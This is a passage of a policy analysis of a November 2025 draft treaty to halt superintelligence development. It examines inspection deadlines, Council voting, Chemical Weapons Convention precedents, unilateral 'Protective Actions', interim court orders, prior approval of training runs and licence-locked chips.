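| Acknowledge a complaint | 36 hours | No separate deadline |
| Explain | 5 days | 10 days |
| Decide whether to inspect | No deadline | 12 hours to stop the inspection |
| Let inspectors into the site | 24 hours after the Council calls the inspection | Up to 108 hours after they reach the country |
| Rule on the breach | No deadline | No deadline |

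In the example of the six-week training run, a rival's intelligence service noticed the run on day 10. If its government complained the same day, the explanation would be due by day 15. If the Council called an inspection at once, the inspectors would get in by day 16. To leave a week for the response, as before, the Council would have to rule by day 35, leaving 19 days for the inspection and the ruling. The response might take less than a week, since the inspectors would already be at the site with the chips.

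A government can request an inspection without waiting for the explanation. If the Council agreed on the same day, the inspectors could enter on day 11. But a violator with 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days, before the explanation was due. The deadlines suit searches for undeclared sites and inspections of large runs that take weeks.

During the 24 hours before inspectors get access, officials from another party may watch the site and check people and vehicles that leave it. This would make it hard to remove thousands of chips, but it would not prevent the operator from deleting records or sending files away. A fast data-centre connection can carry roughly a hundred copies of a large model in a day, so inspectors who arrive on time may still find that the model's weights are gone.

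The draft's other deadlines are longer. Governments have 120 days to register every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, and must update the register at least every 90 days. They must announce chip transfers 14 days ahead. A government that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. During that time, it must give up its large clusters or make them unusable. Inspectors would monitor the registered clusters continuously, which makes these long periods less of a weakness.

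### The missing deadline for a ruling

Scher and colleagues chose such short periods in the hope that the procedure would be "fast enough for parties to wait for rulings before taking Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures that range from sabotage to air strikes. But the deadlines apply only to the accused government. The Council has no deadline for calling an inspection or for ruling on what the inspectors find.

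The Council may also never decide, because every active decision requires consensus and the draft does not exclude an accused member from the vote. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, and later a finding against itself. Either could do the same for a friendly government.

The draft's process for changing rules is faster than its process for applying them. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can lower a compute threshold immediately, and the change lasts 30 days unless a Council member vetoes it. One official could therefore make a certain kind of training run illegal immediately, but the draft sets no deadline for establishing that someone has carried one out.

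An earlier version had a different Council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposed 15 members. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the parties would elect the other ten. A simple majority could approve an inspection. The number of governments needed to prevent one differs greatly between the three designs:

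| | Draft of November 2025 | Earlier draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the Council | 2 at first | 15 | 41 |
| An inspection goes ahead if | Every member agrees | A majority agrees | Fewer than three quarters vote to stop it |
| Members needed to prevent it | 1 | 8, if all vote | 31 |
| Does the accused government vote? | Yes, if it is a member | Yes, if it is a member | No |

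The earlier draft gave the Council 24 hours to agree on a technical change, after which a majority vote would decide. This rule covered only matters such as compute thresholds, but a similar rule for inspections and findings would fill the gap in the present draft.

Scher and colleagues defend the smaller Council by arguing that an agreement must reflect the dominance of the United States and China in AI, and that fewer members can change the rules more quickly. They also doubt that other powerful countries would join against their own interests. The United States and China might well refuse an agreement under which 13 other governments could vote to send inspectors into their military laboratories, and a fast procedure would not help if they never accepted it.

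Even after a veto, the accuser would have other sources of information. Both countries would run their own verification programmes, and the technical body would pass them everything it learned. The parties would promise not to hide anything from each other's satellites, and whistleblowers could report violations through confidential channels and receive asylum. China could therefore conclude that the United States was cheating even if the United States had blocked the inspection. But China would lack a ruling from a body that other governments regarded as neutral, and would have to decide alone what to do next.

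For these reasons, the procedure would probably work best against third countries. If a hidden data centre turned up in a small state, the United States and China would both want to see it, and two governments can agree within hours. The procedure is much weaker between the two of them, although most frontier AI development takes place on their territory. In those two countries, the agreement would depend on continuous monitoring at the declared sites, which inspectors could enter without the Council's permission.

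Copying the voting rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention would not solve this problem. If the accused government could not vote, the accuser would be the only voter on a Council of two, and either country could send inspectors to the other at will, up to the limit of 20 challenge inspections a year on any party's territory. A reversed vote needs a larger Council, or an official who can decide independently. The Director-General could not fill that role under the present draft, because each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

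### The chemical weapons precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 with 193 parties, bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the inspections. In their draft AI agreement, Scher and colleagues halved the convention's 10-day deadline for clarification to five days, which they think may still be too long.

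Under the convention, a government that receives a poor answer can ask again through the Executive Council, which has 24 hours to forward the question. The accused government then has 10 days to reply. If doubts remain 60 days after the question reached the Council, the government that asked can request a special session of all the parties. It can also request a challenge inspection at any time.

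The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous, abusive or outside the scope of the treaty. Stopping it requires the votes of three quarters of the Council's members, and neither government involved may vote. As with the snapback of sanctions against Iran, action is the default, so the inspection goes ahead if the Council is divided or does nothing.

The inspected government may learn of the inspection only 12 hours before the team lands. It can then negotiate the site's boundaries, and it has up to 108 hours from the team's arrival to grant access within them, so five days may pass between notice and entry. Inspectors can monitor the exits for most of this time, and traces of a nerve agent can persist in soil or on equipment long after a cleanup. Deleted files leave no comparable residue, which is a good reason for the draft's shorter limit of 24 hours.

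No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, and none is known to have done so since, even though the United States has repeatedly accused other parties, including Russia and Iran, of violating the convention.

Diplomats and researchers give several reasons why governments have not used this inspection procedure. An inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the government that requested it and help a guilty government claim innocence. The accuser may have to reveal intelligence to direct inspectors to the right building. The accused government could retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser, perhaps at a sensitive military site. The longer the procedure goes unused, the more dramatic the first request becomes.

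Governments have also had less confrontational options. The OPCW used special missions to investigate reported attacks in Syria. After Sergei and Yulia Skripal were poisoned in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Britain invited OPCW experts to collect samples on its own territory. Both approaches could establish that somebody had used a chemical weapon, but neither allowed inspectors to search a suspected laboratory in another country without that country's consent.

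Challenge inspections may still have been useful. The possibility of one may have discouraged some governments from keeping hidden stocks, though such deterrence would leave no evidence. The convention has also succeeded in other ways. By July 2023, the parties had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, under routine inspections that required no accusation. But the record of challenge inspections makes it doubtful that fast deadlines alone would lead governments to use an inspection procedure.

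An AI agreement might do better, because its inspectors would already be working in many data centres and one more visit would attract less attention. Supporters could also make inspections routine by choosing some sites at random, so that governments wouldn't have to accuse anyone. But governments would be just as reluctant to expose intelligence sources, and the draft relies on national intelligence agencies for much of its information.

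### Ten days to answer about Navalny

The poisoning of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny tested the convention's deadline for clarification. Navalny collapsed on a flight within Russia on 20 August 2020 and was later flown to Berlin for treatment. German, French and Swedish laboratories identified a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which Soviet scientists had developed, and the OPCW's analysis supported their finding. Russia denied any involvement.

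On 5 October 2021, 45 countries formally asked Russia for an explanation under the 10-day rule. Russia replied in time, but largely with questions to Western governments, which it accused of withholding evidence. The 45 countries complained that Russia had not given a substantive answer, but they did not request a challenge inspection.

Russia met the deadline without providing much information. The draft AI agreement could produce the same result in half the time, because it does not specify what an explanation must contain. A government accused of a secret training run might reply within five days that the chips were serving ordinary customers. To prevent this, the parties could agree in advance what a reply must include, such as electricity records, an inventory of the chips and the name of their user. An incomplete reply could then itself count as a breach, as North Korea's refusal of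 inspections did.

The accusers were also slow. They sent their questions 411 days after the poisoning, and a year after the OPCW published its findings. They may have preferred sanctions and quiet diplomacy, or needed time to assemble 45 signatures. Either way, a 10-day limit on the reply could do little to speed up a process that had already taken more than a year. An AI agreement could reduce this delay by requiring the technical body to send the first question automatically whenever its data showed, for example, that a registered cluster had lost chips. No government would then have to decide whether a complaint was worth the harm to diplomatic relations.

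### Acting alone

Article XII of the draft allows a party that does not want to wait to take Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence or is about to start. These actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The target may be a government that never joined the agreement.

Several conditions limit this power. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must try to spare civilians. The attacker may not use the action to gain territory or overthrow a government. It must normally begin with milder measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As soon as security permits, it must announce publicly what it is attacking, why, and under what conditions it will stop. The other parties promise not to treat an action that meets these conditions as aggression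 or retaliate against it. The Council reviews each action afterwards.

Scher and colleagues defend the article partly as realistic. They argue that governments already use force against programmes they fear, and that no treaty can stop a government from doing what it considers necessary for its survival. They cite the American and British air strikes on Iraq in 1998, the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, and the bombing of Iran in 2025. They think an explicit rule can at least define when force is acceptable and when it has to end. They also think that a clear threat makes violations less likely, and that forces could probably disable a data centre without much harm to its surroundings.

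MIRI describes the whole agreement's purpose in similar terms. Governments that recognised the danger of superintelligence might attack each other's projects even without an agreement, so the agreement offers them inspections, a dispute procedure and an orderly way out as alternatives. In discussing countries outside the agreement, MIRI also argues that a government that discovered a forbidden project might join the race itself if it doubted that anyone could stop the project. Credible enforcement would give it a reason to keep to the rules.

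MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) goes further, comparing the agreement to a wartime alliance such as that between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. It argues that some powerful people are so attracted by the promise of superintelligence that no threat will deter them, so others must make it impossible for them to succeed. This is in tension with the defence by Scher and colleagues, who call deterrence central to the agreement's effectiveness. Threats may well deter all but a few governments. But if some violators cannot be deterred, the parties would sometimes have to carry out their threats, and people would die if the parties were mistaken about who was violating the agreement.

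The 1998 strikes on Iraq are a mixed precedent. They damaged some weapons facilities, but they also ended the main source of reliable information about what remained, because UN weapons inspectors left just before the strikes and Iraq did not readmit them for almost four years. Iran has likewise kept inspectors away from most of its nuclear sites since 2025. If an attack on a data centre had the same effect, other governments would find it much harder to learn whether a second, hidden site existed.

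The legal basis is also weak. The draft refers to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers accept force against an attack that is clearly imminent, but a training run is not an armed attack and may be years away from causing one. In 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The parties to an AI agreement could promise not to punish each other for such strikes, but they could not remove the Charter's protection from a country that had never signed the agreement, and their own Charter obligations would override it.

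Another problem is that a party may skip the milder measures in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Almost any forbidden training run is time-sensitive, since it could end within days or weeks, whereas sanctions take months to have an effect. A government that wanted to strike first could therefore nearly always invoke this exception. It could also truthfully argue that nobody knew when the Council would decide, since rulings have no deadline.

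The review after an attack would do little to restrain the strongest parties. A government that believes an attack was unjustified can file a complaint, and the attacker must explain itself within five days. But the Council can declare an action improper only by consensus. If the United States bombed a data centre by mistake, a finding against it would need an American vote, whereas a smaller country that attacked could not block a finding against it.

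Force is also a poor remedy between nuclear powers. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, could start a war that killed more people than most AI accidents would. Article XII will therefore probably matter mainly for weaker countries, which may hesitate to join an agreement that exposes them to attack while its two leading members are practically immune. But staying outside would not protect them, since the article also covers non-members, and they would lose access to advanced chips.

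### How often a quick accusation would be right

The draft requires barely more proof for severe measures than for mild ones. It requires credible information before an inspection and credible evidence before a Protective Action. The public statement that accompanies an attack need not include the evidence. How dangerous this is depends on how often credible evidence would be wrong.

Suppose that intelligence agencies report 100 suspicious sites and that 5 of them are really breaking the rules. A quick check recognises 90% of the real breaches but also wrongly flags 10% of the innocent sites. A slower check recognises just as many breaches but wrongly flags only 1% of the innocent sites. All of these numbers are invented. On average, the results would be:

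| | Quick check (10% false alarms) | Slower check (1% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Real breaches flagged | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Innocent sites flagged | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Total accusations | 14 | 5.45 |
| Share of accusations that are right | 32% | 83% |

If 5 of 100 sites are guilty, a check that is right about 90% of the guilty sites and 90% of the innocent ones would still be wrong in about two out of three accusations. On average, it would accuse 9.5 innocent sites and 4.5 guilty ones.

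The result depends heavily on how common cheating is. If only 1 of the 100 sites were breaking the rules, 8% of accusations based on the quick check would be correct, compared with 90% if half the sites were. Nobody could know in advance how common cheating would be under an AI agreement. A government that expected widespread cheating would therefore trust the same evidence far more than one that did not, even if neither agency had made a mistake in its analysis.

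Even the quick check would be good enough to justify an inspection. Fourteen visits would stay below the limit of 20 a year if all the sites were in one country, and 9.5 of them would waste the inspectors' time and inconvenience the operators. If the same accusations led to air strikes, about two thirds of the strikes would hit data centres that had obeyed the rules.

A second quick check could make up for much of the difference. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 4 of the 4.5 real breaches and wrongly confirm 0.95 of the 9.5 innocent sites. The accusations would then be right in 81% of cases, almost as often as with the slower check, but about one real breach in five would escape instead of one in ten. The two checks would also have to use different evidence, because a second analyst who studied the same satellite image might repeat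 the first one's error.

This favours using a first suspicion only to trigger an inspection, and basing any harsher measure on what the inspection finds. The draft allows this sequence and in most cases encourages it, but if a Council member blocked the inspection, the other governments would have to choose between doing nothing and acting on suspicion alone.

Under the ozone treaty, extra time to check the data cleared Zambia and several other countries, and none of them suffered much from the suspicion. Haste did far more harm in Iraq. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and had worked for 111 days when they had to leave ahead of the American-led invasion. Their head, Hans Blix, had told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months. No technical deadline forced the United States and Britain to hurry, and after the invasion investigators found no stockpiles of the chemical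 and biological weapons that the two governments had cited as a reason for it.

Those who fear superintelligence could reply that missing a real breach is worse than attacking an innocent site. At 32%, acting on an accusation makes sense if a missed breach would be more than about twice as harmful as a mistaken attack. At 8%, it would have to be about 11 times as harmful. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and by that standard a missed breach might be thousands of times worse than a destroyed data centre.

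This reply is valid if the breach could lead to extinction and the attack carried no comparable risk. But it would justify force on almost any evidence, including evidence that was wrong 99 times out of 100, so accurate checks would no longer protect anyone from a mistaken attack. Most runs just above the proposed limit would also produce a model no better than those already available for download. The case for acting quickly is much stronger for a run at or beyond today's frontier, but such runs usually take months, which leaves time for an inspection.

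## Halting suspected activity before a ruling

Governments that suspect a breach could seek a temporary halt to training instead of waiting for a ruling or bombing the data centre. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the developer can resume training from the last saved version and will have lost mainly time and money. A court could order such a halt. An agreement could also forbid developers to start a training run without prior approval, or require chips that stop working unless other governments keep renewing permission.

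### Two interim orders from 1999

An interim measure is an order to stop or preserve something while a decision on a breach is pending. *LaGrand (Germany v. United States of America)* (1999) sets out when the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, can issue one. The judges must see, on a first look, a plausible basis for their jurisdiction, the legal power to decide the dispute. The matter must also be urgent, and one side must face irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that the final judgment could not put right. The judges can issue the order before deciding whether anyone has broken the law.

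A forbidden training run would probably meet these tests if somebody could copy a dangerous model before the treaty body issued its finding. Israel's excess consumption of HCFCs would probably have failed them, since a country can make up for it by consuming less in later years. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets a lower bar for environmental damage, allowing interim measures to prevent "serious harm" even if it is not irreparable.

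Two cases from 1999 illustrate the risks:

| | Southern Bluefin Tuna | LaGrand |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 30 July 1999 | 2 March 1999 |
| Order | 27 August 1999 | 3 March 1999 |
| Hearing before the order | 3 days | None |
| Final ruling | 4 August 2000 | 27 June 2001 |
| Result | Arbitrators lacked jurisdiction and revoked the order | Court ruled that the United States had breached the order |

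In 1998, when the southern bluefin tuna stock was at its lowest recorded level, Japan began to catch extra fish under what it called an experimental programme to learn more about the stock. Australia and New Zealand considered this a breach of the Law of the Sea convention and started arbitration. After giving Japan two weeks to agree on interim measures, they asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an order. In the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), the judges conceded that they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but they imposed catch limits by 18 votes to four, reasoning that the countries should act "with prudence and caution".

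The order required Japan to keep to its last agreed quota of 6,065 tonnes and count the experimental catch against it, much as the Kyoto Protocol deducted an excess from a country's next allowance. But Japan had already promised to end that year's programme on a date that fell four days after the order, so the order did more to limit future fishing than to stop the fishing that had caused the complaint.

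The arbitrators who took over the case decided by four votes to one that they had no jurisdiction, because the three countries had agreed in a separate 1993 tuna treaty on a way of settling disputes that required everyone's consent. Japan had raised this objection from the start. By the time of the decision, the limits had applied for 343 days. The mistake probably did Japan little harm, because it had accepted the same quota earlier and the uncaught fish were still in the sea.

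In the LaGrand case, the Court had jurisdiction, but its order failed to prevent an execution. An Arizona court had sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death for a murder during an attempted bank robbery. The authorities had failed to tell them promptly after their arrest that they had a right to contact the German consulate. Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999 and planned to execute Walter at 3 p.m. on 3 March. Germany applied to the Court 27 and a half hours before Walter's scheduled execution.

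The Court's vice-president wrote to the American government the same day, asking it to act so that any order could take effect. At nine the next morning, the vice-president met both sides. Later that day, the Court unanimously ordered the United States to do everything it could to delay the execution. The Court acted on its own initiative, which its rules had allowed since 1936 but which it had never done before.

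The American representative objected that Germany had come very late and that the Court should hear both sides first. The complaint about lateness had some merit, since the German consulate had known about the brothers since 1992, according to the International Court of Justice's *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America) (Merits)* (2001). Germany replied that it had learned only in late February 1999 that Arizona's authorities had known the brothers' nationality all along.

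The federal government forwarded the order to Arizona's governor without asking for a delay, and the US Supreme Court declined to stop the execution. Walter LaGrand died that day. Almost 28 months later, the International Court of Justice ruled by 13 votes to two that the United States had breached the order.

Until that ruling, lawyers disagreed about whether such orders were binding. *Provisional Measures by the ICJ* (2002) points to the weak wording of the Court's statute, which empowers it only to "indicate" measures. *Thou Shalt not Violate Provisional Measures* (2001) describes the orders as frequently disregarded and gives examples from 1951, 1972, 1979 and 1993. Some orders are still disregarded even though their legal status is now clearer. In March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, but Russia continued.

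### An interim order against a training run

In the example of the six-week training run, a rival noticed the run on day 10 and inspectors needed a week to switch off the chips. If the treaty body took 28 days to issue an interim order, as in the tuna case, the chips would stop on day 45, three days after the end of the run. If it took one day, as in the LaGrand case, they would stop on day 18. Because the finding can follow months later, an interim order shortens the decision time in the timing condition, but it does not shorten the time needed for detection.

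Both plans were known in advance, since Japan had announced its programme and Arizona had set a date and time for the execution. A government secretly training a forbidden model, by contrast, could deny that the run existed, and an order would mainly prompt it to finish sooner or move the weights. The tuna order also could not limit catches that nobody reported. In 2006 a review of Japanese fish markets suggested that real catches had far exceeded the official figures for many years, and Japan's quota fell to 3,000 tonnes.

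The parties to an AI agreement could reduce the legal risks in advance, though this would not force a determined violator to obey. They could give one body explicit jurisdiction over any suspected run above a compute threshold and make its interim orders binding as soon as it issued them. Each government would also need a domestic law that let it stop a company's computers within hours. Without one, it might have to plead with a laboratory, as the US government could have pleaded with Arizona.

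An honest developer would bear most of the cost of a mistaken order. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour for each H100 chip, idling 1,000 chips costs $60,000 a day, and idling 100,000 costs $6 million. In the invented example of 100 suspicious sites, the quick check wrongly flagged an average of 9.5 innocent ones. Idling 1,000 chips at each for 30 days would cost about $17 million in total. That cost is tolerable if the check also stops several dangerous runs, and letting the chips do permitted work in the meantime would reduce it. National courts often require whoever requests an interim order to promise compensation if the case fails. An AI agreement could do the same or pay developers from a common fund.

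A developer ordered to pause would also lose time to its competitors, which gives a rival government a reason to make weak accusations. A partial solution is to restrict both sides, as the tuna order did by limiting the catches of Australia and New Zealand as well as Japan's. One dissenting judge doubted the urgency because the two complaining countries had not offered to restrain their own fishing. An accuser that had to pause a comparable training run of its own would gain no lead from the accusation, but it might also hesitate to report a real breach.

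A milder order could let the training run continue but forbid anyone from taking the weights out of the building. This would delay the point at which a breach becomes irreversible and would hardly burden an honest developer. Inspectors could enforce it only in a data centre whose connections and exits they already controlled.

### Approval before the run starts

Judges would face fewer urgent decisions if developers needed permission before starting. Environmental treaties already use this method. Under the Cartagena Protocol, a country must receive notice before the first shipment of a living modified organism intended for release into its environment, such as seed for planting. The country then has 270 days to decide, and its silence does not count as consent.

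The draft by Scher and colleagues requires advance approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Article IV of the earlier draft with a 15-member Council sets out an approval procedure. Before a run starts, the government responsible must send the treaty's agency all training code and an estimate of total computation, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The agency can refuse the run if this access is inadequate. It also approves a list of small changes that the developer may make during the run.

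If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run may start, which is the opposite of the Cartagena Protocol's default. But the agency can extend the period as often as it likes by announcing that it needs more time. A government that considers the delay excessive can appeal to the agency's director or to the Executive Council.

For a declared run, prior approval puts the decision before any breach could begin, so even a slow decision cannot come too late. The delay falls on the developer instead. With 1,000 H100s, the smallest run that needs approval takes about seven hours, so a developer might wait 100 times as long as the run takes. A laboratory that wanted to try ten ideas in a year, using the results of each to plan the next, could spend 300 days waiting. The list of permitted changes would help a little. The Executive Council could also help by voting, with a two-thirds majority,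 to give some kinds of work, such as medical technology, a presumption of approval.

If the agency wrongly refused a run, the developer and its future customers would lose the benefits, whereas a wrong approval, perhaps because nobody read the file within 30 days, would endanger everyone else. The agency's staffing therefore affects safety more than the exact length of the deadline. An understaffed agency could use the unlimited extensions to avoid accidental approvals, but developers would then face delays because of its lack of staff.

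After approving a run, the agency could also monitor it, ask for intermediate versions of the model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. It could also pause a whole class of runs until it considers them safe. Such a pause resembles an interim measure, except that the agency already has the evidence and does not have to wait for a complaint. Each copy of a model that the agency receives is another one that thieves could steal, so it might be safer to examine the copies inside the developer's building.

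Prior approval would not stop a hidden run, since a government that intended to break the rules would not submit its training code. But it would simplify the case after discovery, because accusers would only have to show that an unapproved run above 10^22 FLOP had taken place. The earlier draft also requires a government to report and halt any run above the permitted limit that it discovers on its territory. This would help against a company that had deceived its own government, as some Chinese foam manufacturers may have done with CFC-11, but not against a government that ran the project itself.

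### Chips that stop without a licence

A chip could enforce a halt itself if it worked only with a valid licence, somewhat like software that stops when a subscription ends. The manufacturer would give the chip, or a secure processor beside it, a protected meter and a way to recognise genuine licences. A licence would be a small file with a digital signature, which the chip could check but only the holder of a secret key could produce. It might allow the chip to work for a week, and the operator would request another before the week was over. If the issuer refused, the chip would stop when the current licence expired.

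Several governments could share the power to issue licences by each holding a key. The number of signatures a renewal requires would then determine who could stop the chips, and also how often they would stop by accident. Suppose that licences last a week and that each key holder independently fails to sign in time, because of a technical fault or a clerical error, in 1% of weeks:

| Key holders | Signatures needed to renew | Refusals enough to stop the chips | Accidental halts |
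|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | About one a year |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | About one in 65 years |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | About one in 2,000 years |

If the United States and China were the only key holders and both had to sign for the chips to keep running, either could switch off the other's data centres by refusing to sign. On the draft's Executive Council, by contrast, either can block an inspection of itself. If the agreement's technical body held a third key and any two signatures were enough, an accused country could sign for itself and would need one more signature, from either its rival or the technical body. Neither of them could then stop the chips alone.

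Licences would shorten the response time because chips would stop when their current licence ran out, without inspectors having to enter a hostile country. In a week, 1,000 H100s can perform about a quarter of the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP, so a weekly licence would leave a violator little useful time after a refusal. But 100,000 H100s could perform about 24 times the limit in a week, so their licences would have to last hours rather than days. Licences that short would have to be issued automatically, with people intervening only to refuse them.

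A refusal would still require somebody to suspect a breach. The parties could remove that requirement by renewing a licence only after a successful inspection. As with the snapback of sanctions against Iran, inaction would then have consequences, because a government that kept inspectors out would lose its computing without any vote or finding. An honest government would also lose its computing if the inspectors were late.

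### What is missing in 2026

Governments cannot yet stop each other's chips in this way. Finke mentions proposals for shared keys but assumes that the parties to an agreement will not have them and would therefore comply mainly to protect their reputations. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that governments could not reliably verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They consider agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies unverifiable today and only perhaps verifiable after those five years.

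According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, some of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips because they protect customers against hackers. But the working paper predicts that violators will be able to get around both built-in features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. A government under a licensing regime might employ its best engineers to defeat features that customers have good reason to leave intact.

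The millions of AI chips already in use are another obstacle. Governments would have to add a device to each one, keep it under inspection or replace it. New chips would gradually make up more of the total, but 1,000 old ones can reach the proposed limit in a month. An agreement that restricted chip production would also slow their replacement. In the first years, licences could therefore only supplement inspections.

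Tampering is hard to prevent because the violator has the chips in its own buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a secure processor in an enclosure that destroys the AI chip if somebody tries to open it. The study also warns that a violator who extracted a chip's secret key could make it report a false location. If every chip had its own key, the violator might have to repeat the work 1,000 times, unless all the chips shared a design flaw. A stolen issuing key would be much worse, since the thief could write licences for any number of chips. Splitting the power to issue licences among several holders also reduces this danger, because the thief would need enough keys to reach the required number of signatures.

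Rough delivery or a careless technician might trigger the enclosure, and an honest owner would lose an expensive chip.

A government that holds a key could also abuse it, citing safety while withholding its signature to win a trade dispute or hold back a competitor's industry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends caution with monitoring tools that can also enforce rules, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. China is already suspicious of American chips. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied there were any. China is unlikely to accept American chips with an off switch unless its own experts can examine the design, and the United States would feel the same about Chinese chips.

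A mistaken halt would hurt people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Switching off an entire data centre to stop a suspected training run also stops the models that a hospital or a bank may be using. The operator would lose income, and its customers might lose more. An interim order can single out one run, while a simple chip licence applies to everything the chip does.

Engineers could limit this harm by having chips fall back to a restricted mode when a licence expired. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes limiting the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, and the restricted mode could do the same. The hospital and the bank could then keep using their models. A group of 128 H100s working alone would need about 227 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, more than twice as long as Kyoto's enforcement branch took to decide the Greek case. However,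 Harack and colleagues plan for a future in which developers can train a large model across separate sites with almost no loss of efficiency. If that became possible even over very slow connections, many restricted groups could work together and the delay would shrink.
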